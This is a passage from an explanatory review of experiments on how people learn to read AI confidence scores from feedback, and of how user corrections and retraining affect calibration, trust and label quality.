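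The AI was right half the time in every group. In the standard group, its confidence was usually above 50% when it was right and below 50% when it was wrong. The researchers raised all the scores for a second group (overconfident AI), so the best rule was to accept answers with confidence above about 75%. They lowered all the scores for a third group (underconfident AI), which moved the best cutoff to about 25%. In the last group, they reversed the scores, so low confidence meant the AI was probably right.

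| AI's confidence | Correct judgements, first 10 rounds | Correct judgements, last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people with an overconfident or underconfident AI did as well as those with the standard one. People with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the early rounds. In the last ten rounds, they accepted 19% of its wrong answers and 92% of its right ones.

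Reversed scores were much harder to learn from. Over the last 20 rounds, 44% of the people shown them were still right no more than 60% of the time, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. Some real models also produced reversed scores when guessing writers' ages.

### How one mistake changes the reading of a score

Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model of what participants believed. If *c* is the AI's stated confidence and *v* is how likely the participant thinks the AI is to be right, then

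ln(*v* ÷ (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × ln(*c* ÷ (1 − *c*))

Both sides are log-odds. The intercept *b* is baseline trust, which raises or lowers perceived accuracy at every level of confidence. The slope *w* is sensitivity, or how much perceived accuracy changes with the stated confidence. Someone who takes the scores at face value has *b* = 0 and *w* = 1, and someone who ignores them has *w* = 0.

After each outcome, the participant compares it with what they expected. The outcome *g* is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and the prediction error is δ = *g* − *v*. Both beliefs then move in proportion to this error, at a learning rate α:

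new *b* = *b* + α × δ

new *w* = *w* + α × δ × ln(*c* ÷ (1 − *c*))

Psychologists call this a Rescorla–Wagner rule, after the researchers who developed it to explain conditioning. In the full model, each person has separate learning rates for *b* and *w*, and for right and wrong answers.

On average, participants started with *b* = 0.60 and *w* = 0.69. Suppose the AI now gives a wrong answer with 90% confidence, and take 0.18 as an illustrative learning rate for both beliefs:

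- The log-odds of 90% are 2.20. Before the outcome, the participant's log-odds are 0.60 + 0.69 × 2.20 = 2.12, which is a perceived accuracy of about 0.89.
- The AI was wrong, so the prediction error is 0 − 0.89 = −0.89.
- Baseline trust falls to 0.60 − 0.18 × 0.89 = 0.44.
- Sensitivity falls to 0.69 − 0.18 × 0.89 × 2.20 = 0.34.
- The log-odds for the next answer given at 90% are about 1.2, so perceived accuracy has dropped to about 0.77.

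A right answer at 90% would have raised perceived accuracy only from 0.89 to 0.90, because the participant already expected it. With these numbers, it takes six right answers at 90% to undo one wrong one. This stronger reaction to wrong answers is reasonable, because if the AI averages nine right answers for every wrong one at this level, the gains and losses balance when perceived accuracy is 90%.

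The mistake also affects how the participant reads other scores. When the AI states 10% confidence, the accuracy the participant expects rises from 0.29 to 0.43, because the participant now thinks the AI's confidence means less. A wrong answer at a stated 50% would have reduced only baseline trust and left *w* unchanged, since the log-odds of 50% are zero.

When Li and Steyvers fitted the model to people's choices, sensitivity rose from about 0.5 to nearly 3 in all groups except the reversed one, where it fell from 0.59 to −1.2. Baseline trust fell from 0.62 to −1.9 with the overconfident AI and rose from 0.57 to 2.5 with the underconfident one. These figures imply a cut-off, the stated confidence at which the average participant thought the AI equally likely to be right or wrong. It started between 20% and 30% in all three groups. With the overconfident AI it moved to about 66%, most of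 the way to the ideal 75%. With the underconfident AI it ended at about 29%, close to where it began. People in that group started out trusting the AI more than would be right for most purposes, but that level of trust suited an underconfident AI, and they mainly learned to apply the cut-off more consistently.

In the model, someone who thinks the AI is 80% likely to be right judges it correct 80% of the time, but the best response to that belief is to judge it correct every time. Some of the apparent rise in sensitivity could therefore come from people answering more decisively without changing their beliefs.

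People who failed to learn the reversed scores ended with a fitted sensitivity of almost exactly zero. They had stopped treating high confidence as a good sign but had not started treating it as a bad one. Their sensitivity hardly changed after wrong answers, with a learning rate of 0.015 against 0.50 for those who succeeded. The researchers sorted people by how well they ended up doing, so these rates mostly describe the difference between the groups rather than explain it.

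### An unusually easy lesson

Few real confidence scores are as informative as these. Someone who knew the pattern could have judged the AI correctly 97% of the time, and the standard scores separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.99. The models' uncertainty in the puzzle experiment by Poelitz and colleagues was far less informative. People who learn to use highly informative scores in 50 rounds might need many times more rounds to learn to use less informative ones, and would gain less from them.

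The AI was wrong half the time, so participants had about 25 errors to learn from. They saw every outcome within seconds, whether or not they had accepted the AI's answer. They had no opinion of their own about the dots to distract them from the confidence score. A doctor has her own view of the patient, which may help her spot the model's errors but may also distract her from the pattern in its scores. The session took about nine minutes, and the researchers did not test whether people later remembered what they had learned.

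### When people learn only the overall accuracy

Many users get a summary of how a model has performed instead of an outcome for every case. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, compared the influence of such a summary with that of the confidence shown on each prediction. They asked 1,224 people to predict whether participants in real speed-dating events would want to see their date again. People made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and confidence, and could then change their answer.

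Each person judged 20 cases, learned how many they had got right and how many the model had, and then judged 20 more. The researchers varied the model's confidence (always below or always above 80%), the accuracy they claimed for the model beforehand (60% or 90%) and its accuracy on the first 20 cases (55% or 95%). On the last 20 cases, everyone saw the same predictions, of which 16 were correct.

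The table shows how much the higher level of each factor changed people's responses to those last 20 cases, in standard deviations. A dash means no detectable effect.

| | Higher confidence | Higher claimed accuracy | Higher observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that predictions were correct | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Agreement with the model | – | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Switching to the model after disagreeing | – | 0.19 | 0.75 |
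| Self-reported trust | – | – | 0.77 |

People who saw high confidence believed more strongly that the predictions were correct, but did not follow them more often. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people treated accuracy as a fact and confidence as only an estimate. They also point out that participants stated their belief on the same 0-to-1 scale as the model's confidence, which may have pulled their answers toward the number they had just seen.

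A record of 20 cases is a weak basis for so much trust or distrust. People who saw the model get 11 of the first 20 right were less willing to follow it on the last 20, even though it was right on about 80% of those and their own first answers were right only about 63% of the time. They would have done better to give the early record less weight.

Each participant saw a model that was either consistently sure or consistently unsure, so the experiment compares models and doesn't show that people ignore differences in confidence between one prediction and the next. It also had no group that went without the summary. The summary did not break down accuracy by confidence, so nobody could have learned from it whether an 85% prediction was more reliable than an 81% one.

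### After a run of confident mistakes

In the learning model, one confident error lowers users' trust far more than one success restores it. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, measured how long this loss of trust lasts. Their participants saw 60 questions, each with an AI's answer and confidence. For each question, they decided whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their decision, and then found out whether they were correct. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could look up the answers.

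One group saw ordinary scores throughout. Another saw ordinary scores for ten questions, then five wrong answers with confidence between 70% and 100%, then ordinary scores for the remaining 45 questions. The second group bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in the first, and judged the AI correctly 78% of the time, compared with 89%. A third group saw five right answers with very low confidence in place of the confident errors. Their bets fell less, but their earnings fell nearly as much. They earned 4.2 cents per question, compared with 4.0 for the group that saw the overconfident answers and 5.2 for the group that saw only ordinary scores.

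In a further experiment, the researchers varied the number of confident errors:

| Confident errors | Later earnings | Average bet after question 40 | Correct judgements up to question 40 | Correct judgements after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 207¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 188¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% |
| 3 | 193¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% |
| 5 | 158¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% |
| 7 | 147¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% |
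| 9 | 118¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% |

People who had seen five or more errors got better at judging the AI again, but they still bet at least a cent less per question than people who had seen none. They seem to have relearned how to read the scores but remained less willing to act on them. A single error had no statistically reliable effect on bets.

It is harder to say whether this caution was a mistake. In the ordinary questions, every answer with confidence above 55% was right and every answer below 45% was wrong, so anyone who went back to reading the scores the old way could have bet the maximum on most questions. But participants couldn't know that the bad run was over. An attentive person could also have become suspicious of very high scores alone, because right answers to ordinary questions never had confidence above 85%. Dhuliawala and colleagues call the ordinary scores calibrated, but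 in the usual sense of the word they were underconfident, because the AI was right 70% of the time with an average confidence of about 57%.

Distrust also spread to other subjects. When the confident errors were confined to either mathematics or trivia questions, the same person's bets fell by 0.94 cents on the affected type and by 0.53 cents on the other. A system that is overconfident on one kind of case could therefore lose users' trust on cases where its scores are sound.

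These results are a further reason to doubt that exaggerating an AI's confidence would still help once users saw outcomes, because exaggeration produces more confident errors. However, the betting session lasted under seven minutes on average, and Dhuliawala and colleagues note that reactions may be milder when people use a system occasionally over a longer period.

### Forecasts that admit they may be wrong

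If confident errors damage trust, users should lose less trust in a wrong forecast when it stated its uncertainty. Weather researchers have tested this with long series of forecasts and outcomes. In LeClerc (2014), *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, 304 people managed road maintenance over 120 simulated winter nights. Each night they could pay $1,000 to salt the roads or risk a $6,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. They then saw the actual temperature.

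Some people saw only the predicted temperature. Others also saw the chance of freezing, as a percentage or as a number of days out of 100, and another group saw advice to salt or not to salt. Halfway through, the typical forecast error doubled from about 3°F to 6.5°F. The table shows how much worse than the best choice people's decisions were, on average, after adjusting for luck:

| Forecast | Smaller errors | Larger errors |
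|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $140 | $521 |
| Temperature and advice | $127 | $459 |
| Temperature and percentage | $91 | $355 |
| Temperature and days out of 100 | $89 | $320 |

LeClerc concluded that probabilities reduced the harm from larger errors. They did in dollars, but the pattern is much less clear in relative terms, because every group's loss grew to between 3.6 and 3.9 times its earlier size. But on nights when salting was the better choice in both periods, people with probabilities salted more often after the errors grew (72%, up from 64%), while the others salted less often (58%, down from 63%). The probabilities reflected the greater uncertainty, whereas the predicted temperatures looked the same as before.

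People who saw probabilities trusted the forecasts more overall, but their trust did not fall measurably less when the errors grew. They did better than the others only when the more accurate forecasts came first. People who saw the large errors first, with or without probabilities, trusted the later, more accurate forecasts less than people who had started with them. Seeing large errors early may lead people to disregard the uncertainty information along with the forecast.

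Burgeno and Joslyn (2023), in *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users' Trust*, found a direct effect on trust. They showed 398 students 130 snowfall forecasts based on records of a real storm. For each forecast, the students advised a school whether to close, learned how much snow had fallen and rated their trust in the forecast. Half the students also saw the probability of six inches or more, the amount at which schools should close.

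Each inch of error raised the odds of a lower trust rating by 13% for students who saw probabilities and by 17% for those who did not. A five-inch error therefore multiplied those odds by 1.8 with probabilities and by 2.2 without. Overall, showing probabilities improved trust and decisions only slightly. Average trust was 3.99 out of 6 with probabilities and 3.82 without. Burgeno and Joslyn think a forecast that mentions other possibilities seems "less wrong" when one of them happens, and that it may seem more honest from the start because people already know that forecasts are uncertain.

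This works only if the probabilities are accurate. Burgeno and Joslyn adjusted theirs to match how often heavy snow fell. In an earlier experiment of theirs, heavy snow followed half of the forecasts regardless of the probability shown, and the probabilities brought no benefit. In *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, Harris, Capiola and colleagues describe a similar pattern in earlier research on classification models. In that research, accurate confidence supported trust when performance dropped, although performance mattered most.

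### Showing confidence and outcomes together

Scores and outcomes provide different information, so users could learn more from both together than from either alone. If Dr Ames saw only outcomes, she could learn only that her model was right 80% of the time. If she saw only scores, she would know which predictions were more doubtful but not by how much. With both, she could learn that the model was right 95% of the time when its confidence was high and about 58% when it was low, and compare those figures with her own record on similar patients.

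A full test needs four groups, which see confidence scores, outcomes, both or neither. Recent experiments each cover part of this design. Li and colleagues showed all participants the AI's confidence and gave half of them feedback. The feedback reduced how much the AI's confidence influenced participants' own confidence.

There is better evidence that people need some kind of feedback to learn at all. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), people who were told the answer after each text got steadily better at telling human writing from AI writing. Their odds of answering correctly rose by about 5% per text, or 70% over ten, while people without feedback did not improve. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports no overall learning when people received AI recommendations without finding out which were right. It proposes testing separately whether people learn how reliable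 the AI is and how reliable they are themselves, since they need to know both to choose between the AI's judgement and their own. Neither experiment varied a confidence display.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed earlier experiments to see whether outcome feedback helped people and AI systems work together better. Most of those experiments report only average performance, which hides any improvement from the first trial to the last. In three studies with data on every trial, participants learned to side with the AI when it was the better judge, but only if they had informative signals to go on. This fits the idea that feedback works best when people have something to connect the outcomes to, though a confidence score is only one such signal.

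*What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Cabitza and Vicente, 2026) comes nearer to the full design. In this study, 289 medical students diagnosed simulated cases with an AI's advice, with its advice and confidence, or with feedback after each case on whether they and the AI had been right. They later diagnosed 30 cases without help, where the correct diagnosis depended on a criterion nobody had told them about. Cabitza and Vicente interpret the results as showing that what students learn depends on the kind of support they get. With three groups, the study can compare confidence with feedback but can't fully separate their effects from the effect of combining them. The paper also points out that the right answer was "positive" in all 30 final cases, so a student who had simply become more willing to say "positive" would look like one who had discovered the criterion.

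In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), participants first estimated the probability that each of 100 pictured cells was a blast, an immature blood cell, and saw the true answer every time. In the next phase, they made their own estimate and then saw an AI's prediction, either as a probability or as a plain classification. In the last phase, they received no feedback. According to the title, a miscalibrated AI can improve people's calibration. One possible explanation is that the AI's error offsets the user's, as when an overconfident person moves towards an underconfident AI's estimate and ends up nearer the truth. The confidence score that best helps users learn may therefore differ from the one that best helps them make decisions, and trainees might need a different display from specialists.

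### Why ordinary work teaches less

In ordinary work, outcomes often come late, after several decisions have contributed to them. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) had 26 people play a naval game in which one AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to use for defence and another how many to use for attack. Players made a decision every minute for up to seven minutes and received a score at the end. After a bad game, they often postponed their attacks in the next one, although the timing of their defence had mattered more.

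Half of the players saw each adviser's confidence, which might have helped them work out which advice had been weak. But the scores were logarithms of probabilities, which few people could interpret. Parakh and Feigh don't report whether seeing the scores helped, and 13 people per group would have been too few to detect anything but a large effect. A doctor faces a similar problem in working out which input was weak when a patient deteriorates months after a model, a scan and two colleagues all contributed to the diagnosis.

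Errors are also rarer in ordinary work than in these experiments. Suppose a model gives 99% to predictions that are right 97% of the time, so that it makes three times as many errors as its scores imply. If doctors each saw 50 such predictions, what each one learned about the scores would depend mostly on chance, and 22% of them would see no errors. If the model were truly right 99% of the time, 9% of doctors would still see two or more errors in 50 and might conclude that its scores were inflated.

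People can learn the wrong lesson from rare events even when they see every outcome. Given the costs in LeClerc's experiment, people should have salted the roads whenever the chance of freezing was above 17% ($1,000 to salt ÷ $6,000 penalty). After 120 nights, the 20 people who said they used a percentage cut-off gave an average of 31%. When the chance of freezing is 20%, leaving the roads unsalted turns out well four nights in five, so it seems like a good choice even though it loses money over a whole winter. Only two of the 226 people whose strategies LeClerc analysed mentioned weighing the cost of salting against the penalty.

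Users' decisions may also determine which outcomes they see. A loan officer who approves only applicants with at least an 80% predicted chance of repaying will never find out whether those at 60% would have repaid. If 85% of them would have, she can't learn from her own results that the model is underconfident about them. She will tend to notice when she trusts the model too much, because she sees the loans that go bad, but trusting it too little keeps her from making the loans that would show her the mistake. Participants in the betting game learned the right answer even when they bet nothing, so a loan officer who lost trust in a model after a few confident errors would have fewer chances than they did to regain it.

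For a doctor, the results she sees can instead make a model look more accurate than it is. Suppose a model clears 200 patients with 95% confidence, and 20 of them have tumours, twice as many as the score implies. If only five of those 20 return with symptoms within a year, the model will seem to her to have been right 97.5% of the time. She will conclude that its scores are too cautious and may trust them more.

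A hospital can pool its doctors' cases to measure how often a model's "90%" is right more precisely than any one doctor could. An estimate from one doctor's 20 cases has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, while an estimate from 2,000 pooled cases has a margin of about 1.3. The hospital could follow up a random sample of the patients the model had cleared, then show doctors the model's actual accuracy at each level of confidence. Rechkemmer and Yin recommend a similar tool, which would update people's estimates of a model's calibration and show how uncertain those estimates still are. Their results suggest that people would pay attention to it, since a single summary of 20 cases had a large effect on whom they believed. The hospital would have to collect new figures after each change to the model, including changes based on its doctors' corrections.

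## When users' corrections go back into the model

Some systems use a doctor's corrections to retrain the model. In *active learning*, software chooses which cases a person should label. For a cancer model, it might work like this:

1. The model gives each patient a prediction and a confidence score, and the software sends the doctor the patients with the lowest scores.
2. The doctor confirms or corrects each prediction.
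3. The software stores her answer as a *label*, which the model will treat as the right answer in training.
4. Developers retrain the model with the new labels. Its predictions and confidence may then change for any patient, including those she never reviewed.

### Why uncertain cases can teach a model more

If a calibrated model is 99% confident in a diagnosis, the doctor will probably confirm it, so her label will add little information. The label's entropy is about 0.08 bits, compared with 1 bit when the model is 50% confident.

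Suppose cancer is present whenever a blood marker is above some cut-off between 0 and 100, and a model has to find it. The model's confidence is lowest for patients in the middle of the range where the cut-off could still lie. Each label for such a patient halves that range, so seven labels narrow it to less than one unit. If the software picked patients at random, most labels would be for patients the model could already classify, and it would need about 250 labels to narrow the range as much.

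Real diseases rarely have such a clean cut-off. When a patient's results are ambiguous (aleatoric uncertainty), a label for her wouldn't settle the diagnosis of the next patient with the same results, and the software would keep sending the doctor patients like these. It could avoid this by comparing the models in an ensemble. The information a label is expected to give about which model is right is

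H(average of the models' probabilities) − average of H(each model's probability)

Disagreement between models can be measured as the entropy of their average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. If two models both give a patient a 50% chance of cancer, the result is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. If one gives a second patient 5% and the other gives 95%, the average is still 50%, but the result is 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits. The doctor would see the same score for both patients, but only the second is worth sending to her for a correction to train the models.

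The doctor also has to be more accurate than the model on the cases she labels. Of the 40 low-confidence patients in the earlier example, Dr Ames diagnosed 28 correctly, the model 23 and Dr Brook 22. Dr Brook's labels would be slightly less accurate than the model's predictions. Biopsy results would be better labels than either doctor's opinion.

Choosing only low-confidence cases for review also leaves out the model's confident mistakes. If the model makes a wrong diagnosis with 95% confidence, the software won't send that case for review, so the doctor has no chance to correct it.

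### Labels that copy the model

Users often see the model's answer before they give their own, which can influence the label they choose. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured this effect in a preregistered experiment with 410 people. In the main part, participants chose which of 20 themes applied to each of 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about vaccines and community health. Five people labelled each excerpt, and the researchers kept the themes that at least three of them chose.

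When people worked without help, they chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had suggested for the same excerpts. When they saw its suggestions, they chose 81% to 87% of them, whether or not they knew the suggestions came from an AI. People with suggestions also felt more confident in their answers but worked no faster.

The researchers then scored GPT-4 against both sets of labels using F1, which reaches 1 when a model finds every correct theme and adds no wrong ones. GPT-4's answers were the same in both comparisons, but it scored 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Some of the extra agreement may have been justified, because the themes were open to interpretation and people working unaided might have overlooked good ones. But a developer who saw only the second score could not tell how much of it came from people copying the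 model.

Copying can also hide poor calibration. Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to each of 100 diagnoses, of which 70 are right. If doctors confirm all 70 and accept 15 of the 30 wrong ones, the records will show 85 correct diagnoses. The model will seem overconfident by 5 percentage points instead of 20, and retraining on those labels will reinforce the 15 mistakes.

Schroeder and colleagues suggest that showing the model's confidence or alternative answers might reduce copying, but they did not test this. People tend to follow high-confidence predictions, so showing confidence might reduce copying of low-confidence answers but increase copying of high-confidence mistakes. A hospital could get more independent labels by having doctors diagnose a random sample of patients before seeing the model's answers.

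Some systems also use the model's own predictions as labels. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) studied repeated retraining on a mixture of human labels and labels from the previous version of the model. Accuracy improved as the data grew, but bias also increased, so rising accuracy doesn't show that this kind of retraining is harmless.

### What giving corrections does to trust

A user who reviews only low-confidence cases sees the model at its worst and could easily underestimate it.

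Iuzzolino, Umada and colleagues (2020), in *In Automation We Trust*, tested whether this kind of selection affects trust. Theirs is the closest experiment to a confidence display combined with user corrections. The 605 participants checked a system's labels on 25 pictures of dogs and corrected any they thought were wrong. Each group saw either no confidence information or one of six displays, including a percentage, bars and scatter plots. The researchers also varied which pictures people saw. After a short pause in which the system supposedly learned from the corrections, everyone judged its labels on 25 more pictures, this time without a confidence display. The system's confidence was low for half of these pictures and high for the other half.

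| Pictures checked at first | Labels changed later | Trust afterwards, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence only | 22% | 3.98 |
| Low to high confidence | 18% | 4.46 |
| Random order | 17% | 4.50 |
| High to low confidence | 17% | 4.55 |
| High confidence only | 11% | 4.87 |

Active learning usually selects low-confidence cases, and selecting these led to the least trust and the most changed labels. The type of display had no consistent effect by itself, though some displays had an effect when combined with particular selections of pictures.

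The people who trusted the system least may have been right. The confidence levels imply that about a fifth of the system's later labels were incorrect. People who had seen only low-confidence pictures changed about that many labels, whereas people who had seen only high-confidence ones changed about half as many, so they must have missed many errors. The paper doesn't report which changes were correct, so we can't tell which group judged the system better. The system never learned from anyone's corrections.

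In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) studied how correcting a system affects users' trust in it. They showed 153 people three rounds of 30 images in which a simulated system had drawn boxes around faces. One group fixed mistakes by adding or deleting boxes and was told that the system would learn from these corrections. The other group only said whether each result was right. Depending on the participant, the system's accuracy rose from 70% to 90%, stayed at 80% or fell from 90% to 70%, but everyone saw 18 errors in total.

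People who made corrections thought the system was less accurate and trusted it less, even when it improved. Making corrections accounted for about 3.5% of the variation in their accuracy estimates and 4.9% of the variation in trust. Honeycutt and colleagues think people remembered the errors better because they had spent time fixing them.

The two groups differed both in whether they made corrections and in whether they believed the system was learning. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) separated these two factors in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*. Their first experiment had 107 participants and used the same face task, with accuracy fixed at 80%. Believing that the system was learning made no detectable difference. According to the abstract, corrections lowered trust and perceived accuracy, but in the results section the effect on trust is not significant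 and the effect on perceived accuracy is borderline (p = 0.050). People who made corrections did think the system had changed more for the worse. This is weak support for the earlier finding, especially since the data for two of the four groups came from the 2020 experiment.

Two further experiments, with 144 online workers and 94 students, used a system that classified textbook passages as history or computer science. Some participants gave no feedback, some corrected the subject, and others both corrected the subject and chose the words that best identified it. Feedback had no detectable effect on trust or perceived accuracy in either experiment. The researchers suggest that corrections reduce trust when there is one right answer, but not when people can adjust the system to match their own opinions.

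The experiments don't establish that subjectivity explains why people who corrected the text system didn't lose trust in it. Choosing the best words was partly a matter of opinion, but identifying the subject of each passage was not, and people who corrected only the subject didn't lose trust either. The text system also explained its answers by highlighting words, which the face system did not do. Honeycutt and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary subjectivity directly.

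*No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) found that giving feedback increased trust. Participants reviewed a model's classification of 20 emails as about hockey or baseball. They either gave no feedback, corrected the labels or told the model which words were important. Half of each group also saw the three words that had most influenced each prediction. The model was right about 76% of the time in the first experiment (178 people) and about 94% of the time in the second (180 people).

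People who gave feedback to the weaker model trusted it more and were less frustrated, while people who saw explanations trusted it less and were more frustrated. Feedback had no consistent effect on trust in the stronger model, but people who had to suggest words without seeing the model's words trusted it less than people who neither gave feedback nor saw explanations.

These emails had objectively right answers, so subjectivity can't easily explain why the result differs from the face experiment. The timing of the trust question may matter more. Smith-Renner and colleagues told participants that the model would learn from their feedback after the 20 emails, then asked whether they would trust it with their boss's email, so people may have been rating the better model they expected. People who suggested words to the weaker model also thought it was less accurate than those who gave no feedback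 did, which fits the idea that correcting errors makes them more noticeable. Even among people who gave the weaker model no feedback, 53% thought it would now correctly classify an email it had got wrong.

Neither Honeycutt and colleagues nor Smith-Renner and colleagues showed people the model's confidence in each prediction. Their results therefore don't show whether people would lose less trust after an error if a low confidence score appeared beside it.

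### Whether the model or the user improved

Smith-Renner and colleagues later retrained their models with each participant's feedback to see whether it would have helped:

| | Original accuracy | With corrected labels | With suggested words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 76.5% | 83.6% | 86.2% |
| Stronger model | 94.4% | 95.1% | 95.8% |

The weaker model gained more partly because it had learned from only 16 emails, compared with 200 for the stronger model, so 20 new labels more than doubled its data. The researchers did not choose emails on which the models had low confidence, so these gains don't show the benefit of asking people about uncertain cases. They also don't show that people became better judges. Participants already classified 91% or 92% of the emails correctly and marked most of the rest "not sure".

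*Reciprocal Human-Machine Learning* describes Fusion, a text-classification system in which experts and a model repeatedly exchange feedback so that both can learn. But no known study has shown users the model's confidence in each case, retrained the model on their corrections, and tracked the accuracy of both users and model over time.

Joint accuracy alone would not show whether the user or the model had improved. Suppose a doctor and a model together diagnose 83 of 100 patients correctly in January and 87 of 100 similar patients in July, after several updates to the model. Researchers could ask her to diagnose another 100 similar patients in July with the January model. If she got 83 right, the improvement probably came from the new model. If she got 85 right, about two points came from her own learning, either about the disease or about how to use the model. Testing her without any model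 would help to separate these two kinds of learning. The researchers would also need labels that didn't depend on the model's answers, because otherwise copying those answers could look like progress.

### When an update changes what a score means

Retraining can make a model more accurate but worsen its users' decisions. In an experiment in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal et al., 2019), people worked with an AI to decide whether objects were defective. They had to learn which objects it tended to get wrong, such as blue squares. Some updates only removed errors, so the AI might now fail only on small blue squares, and joint performance improved. Other updates made the AI more accurate overall but introduced new kinds of error, and joint performance fell.

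A new model's overall accuracy doesn't show whether the update added mistakes. Suppose the old model is right for 80 of 100 patients and the new one is right for 86 of the same 100. The new model may have corrected six mistakes and added none, or corrected 16 and added ten. In the second case, the ten new mistakes are on patients for whom the doctor had good reason to trust the old model. Developers can penalise new errors during retraining, though this may reduce overall accuracy.

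Better calibration can cause a similar problem. In the dot experiment by Li and Steyvers, people with an overconfident AI learned to accept its answers only when its confidence was above about 66%. If developers then corrected the overconfidence, people should start accepting answers with confidence above 50%. Suppose the updated AI gave 100 answers with confidence between 50% and 66%, averaging 58%, and 58 were right. People who kept their old rule would reject all 100 and judge only 42 correctly, whereas they would judge 58 correctly by accepting them all.

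Retraining can also make a calibrated score misleading when people have acted on the old score. Suppose a hospital model predicts a 60% risk of deterioration for each of 100 patients. Staff give them extra care, and only 20 deteriorate. If developers retrain the model on these outcomes without recording the extra care, it will predict a 20% risk for similar patients. Staff who see that score may then stop giving the extra care, and 60 of the next 100 patients may deteriorate.

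*Model Updating After Interventions Paradoxically Introduces Bias* describes this problem mathematically. It can occur even if every label is accurate and no user makes a correction. *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, 2025) suggests that leaving outcomes the model may have influenced out of the retraining data could reduce the bias.

Hospitals can't avoid the problem by never updating their models. Clinical models can become much less accurate as patients and their surroundings change, although updates carry their own risks (Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues, 2026). Frequent updates may also leave users too little time to learn what the confidence scores mean. If a doctor needed to see 50 outcomes to learn this and saw ten a month, a model updated every three months would change after she had seen only 30. Before each update, the hospital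 could let her practise with the new model's scores on past patients whose diagnoses are known.
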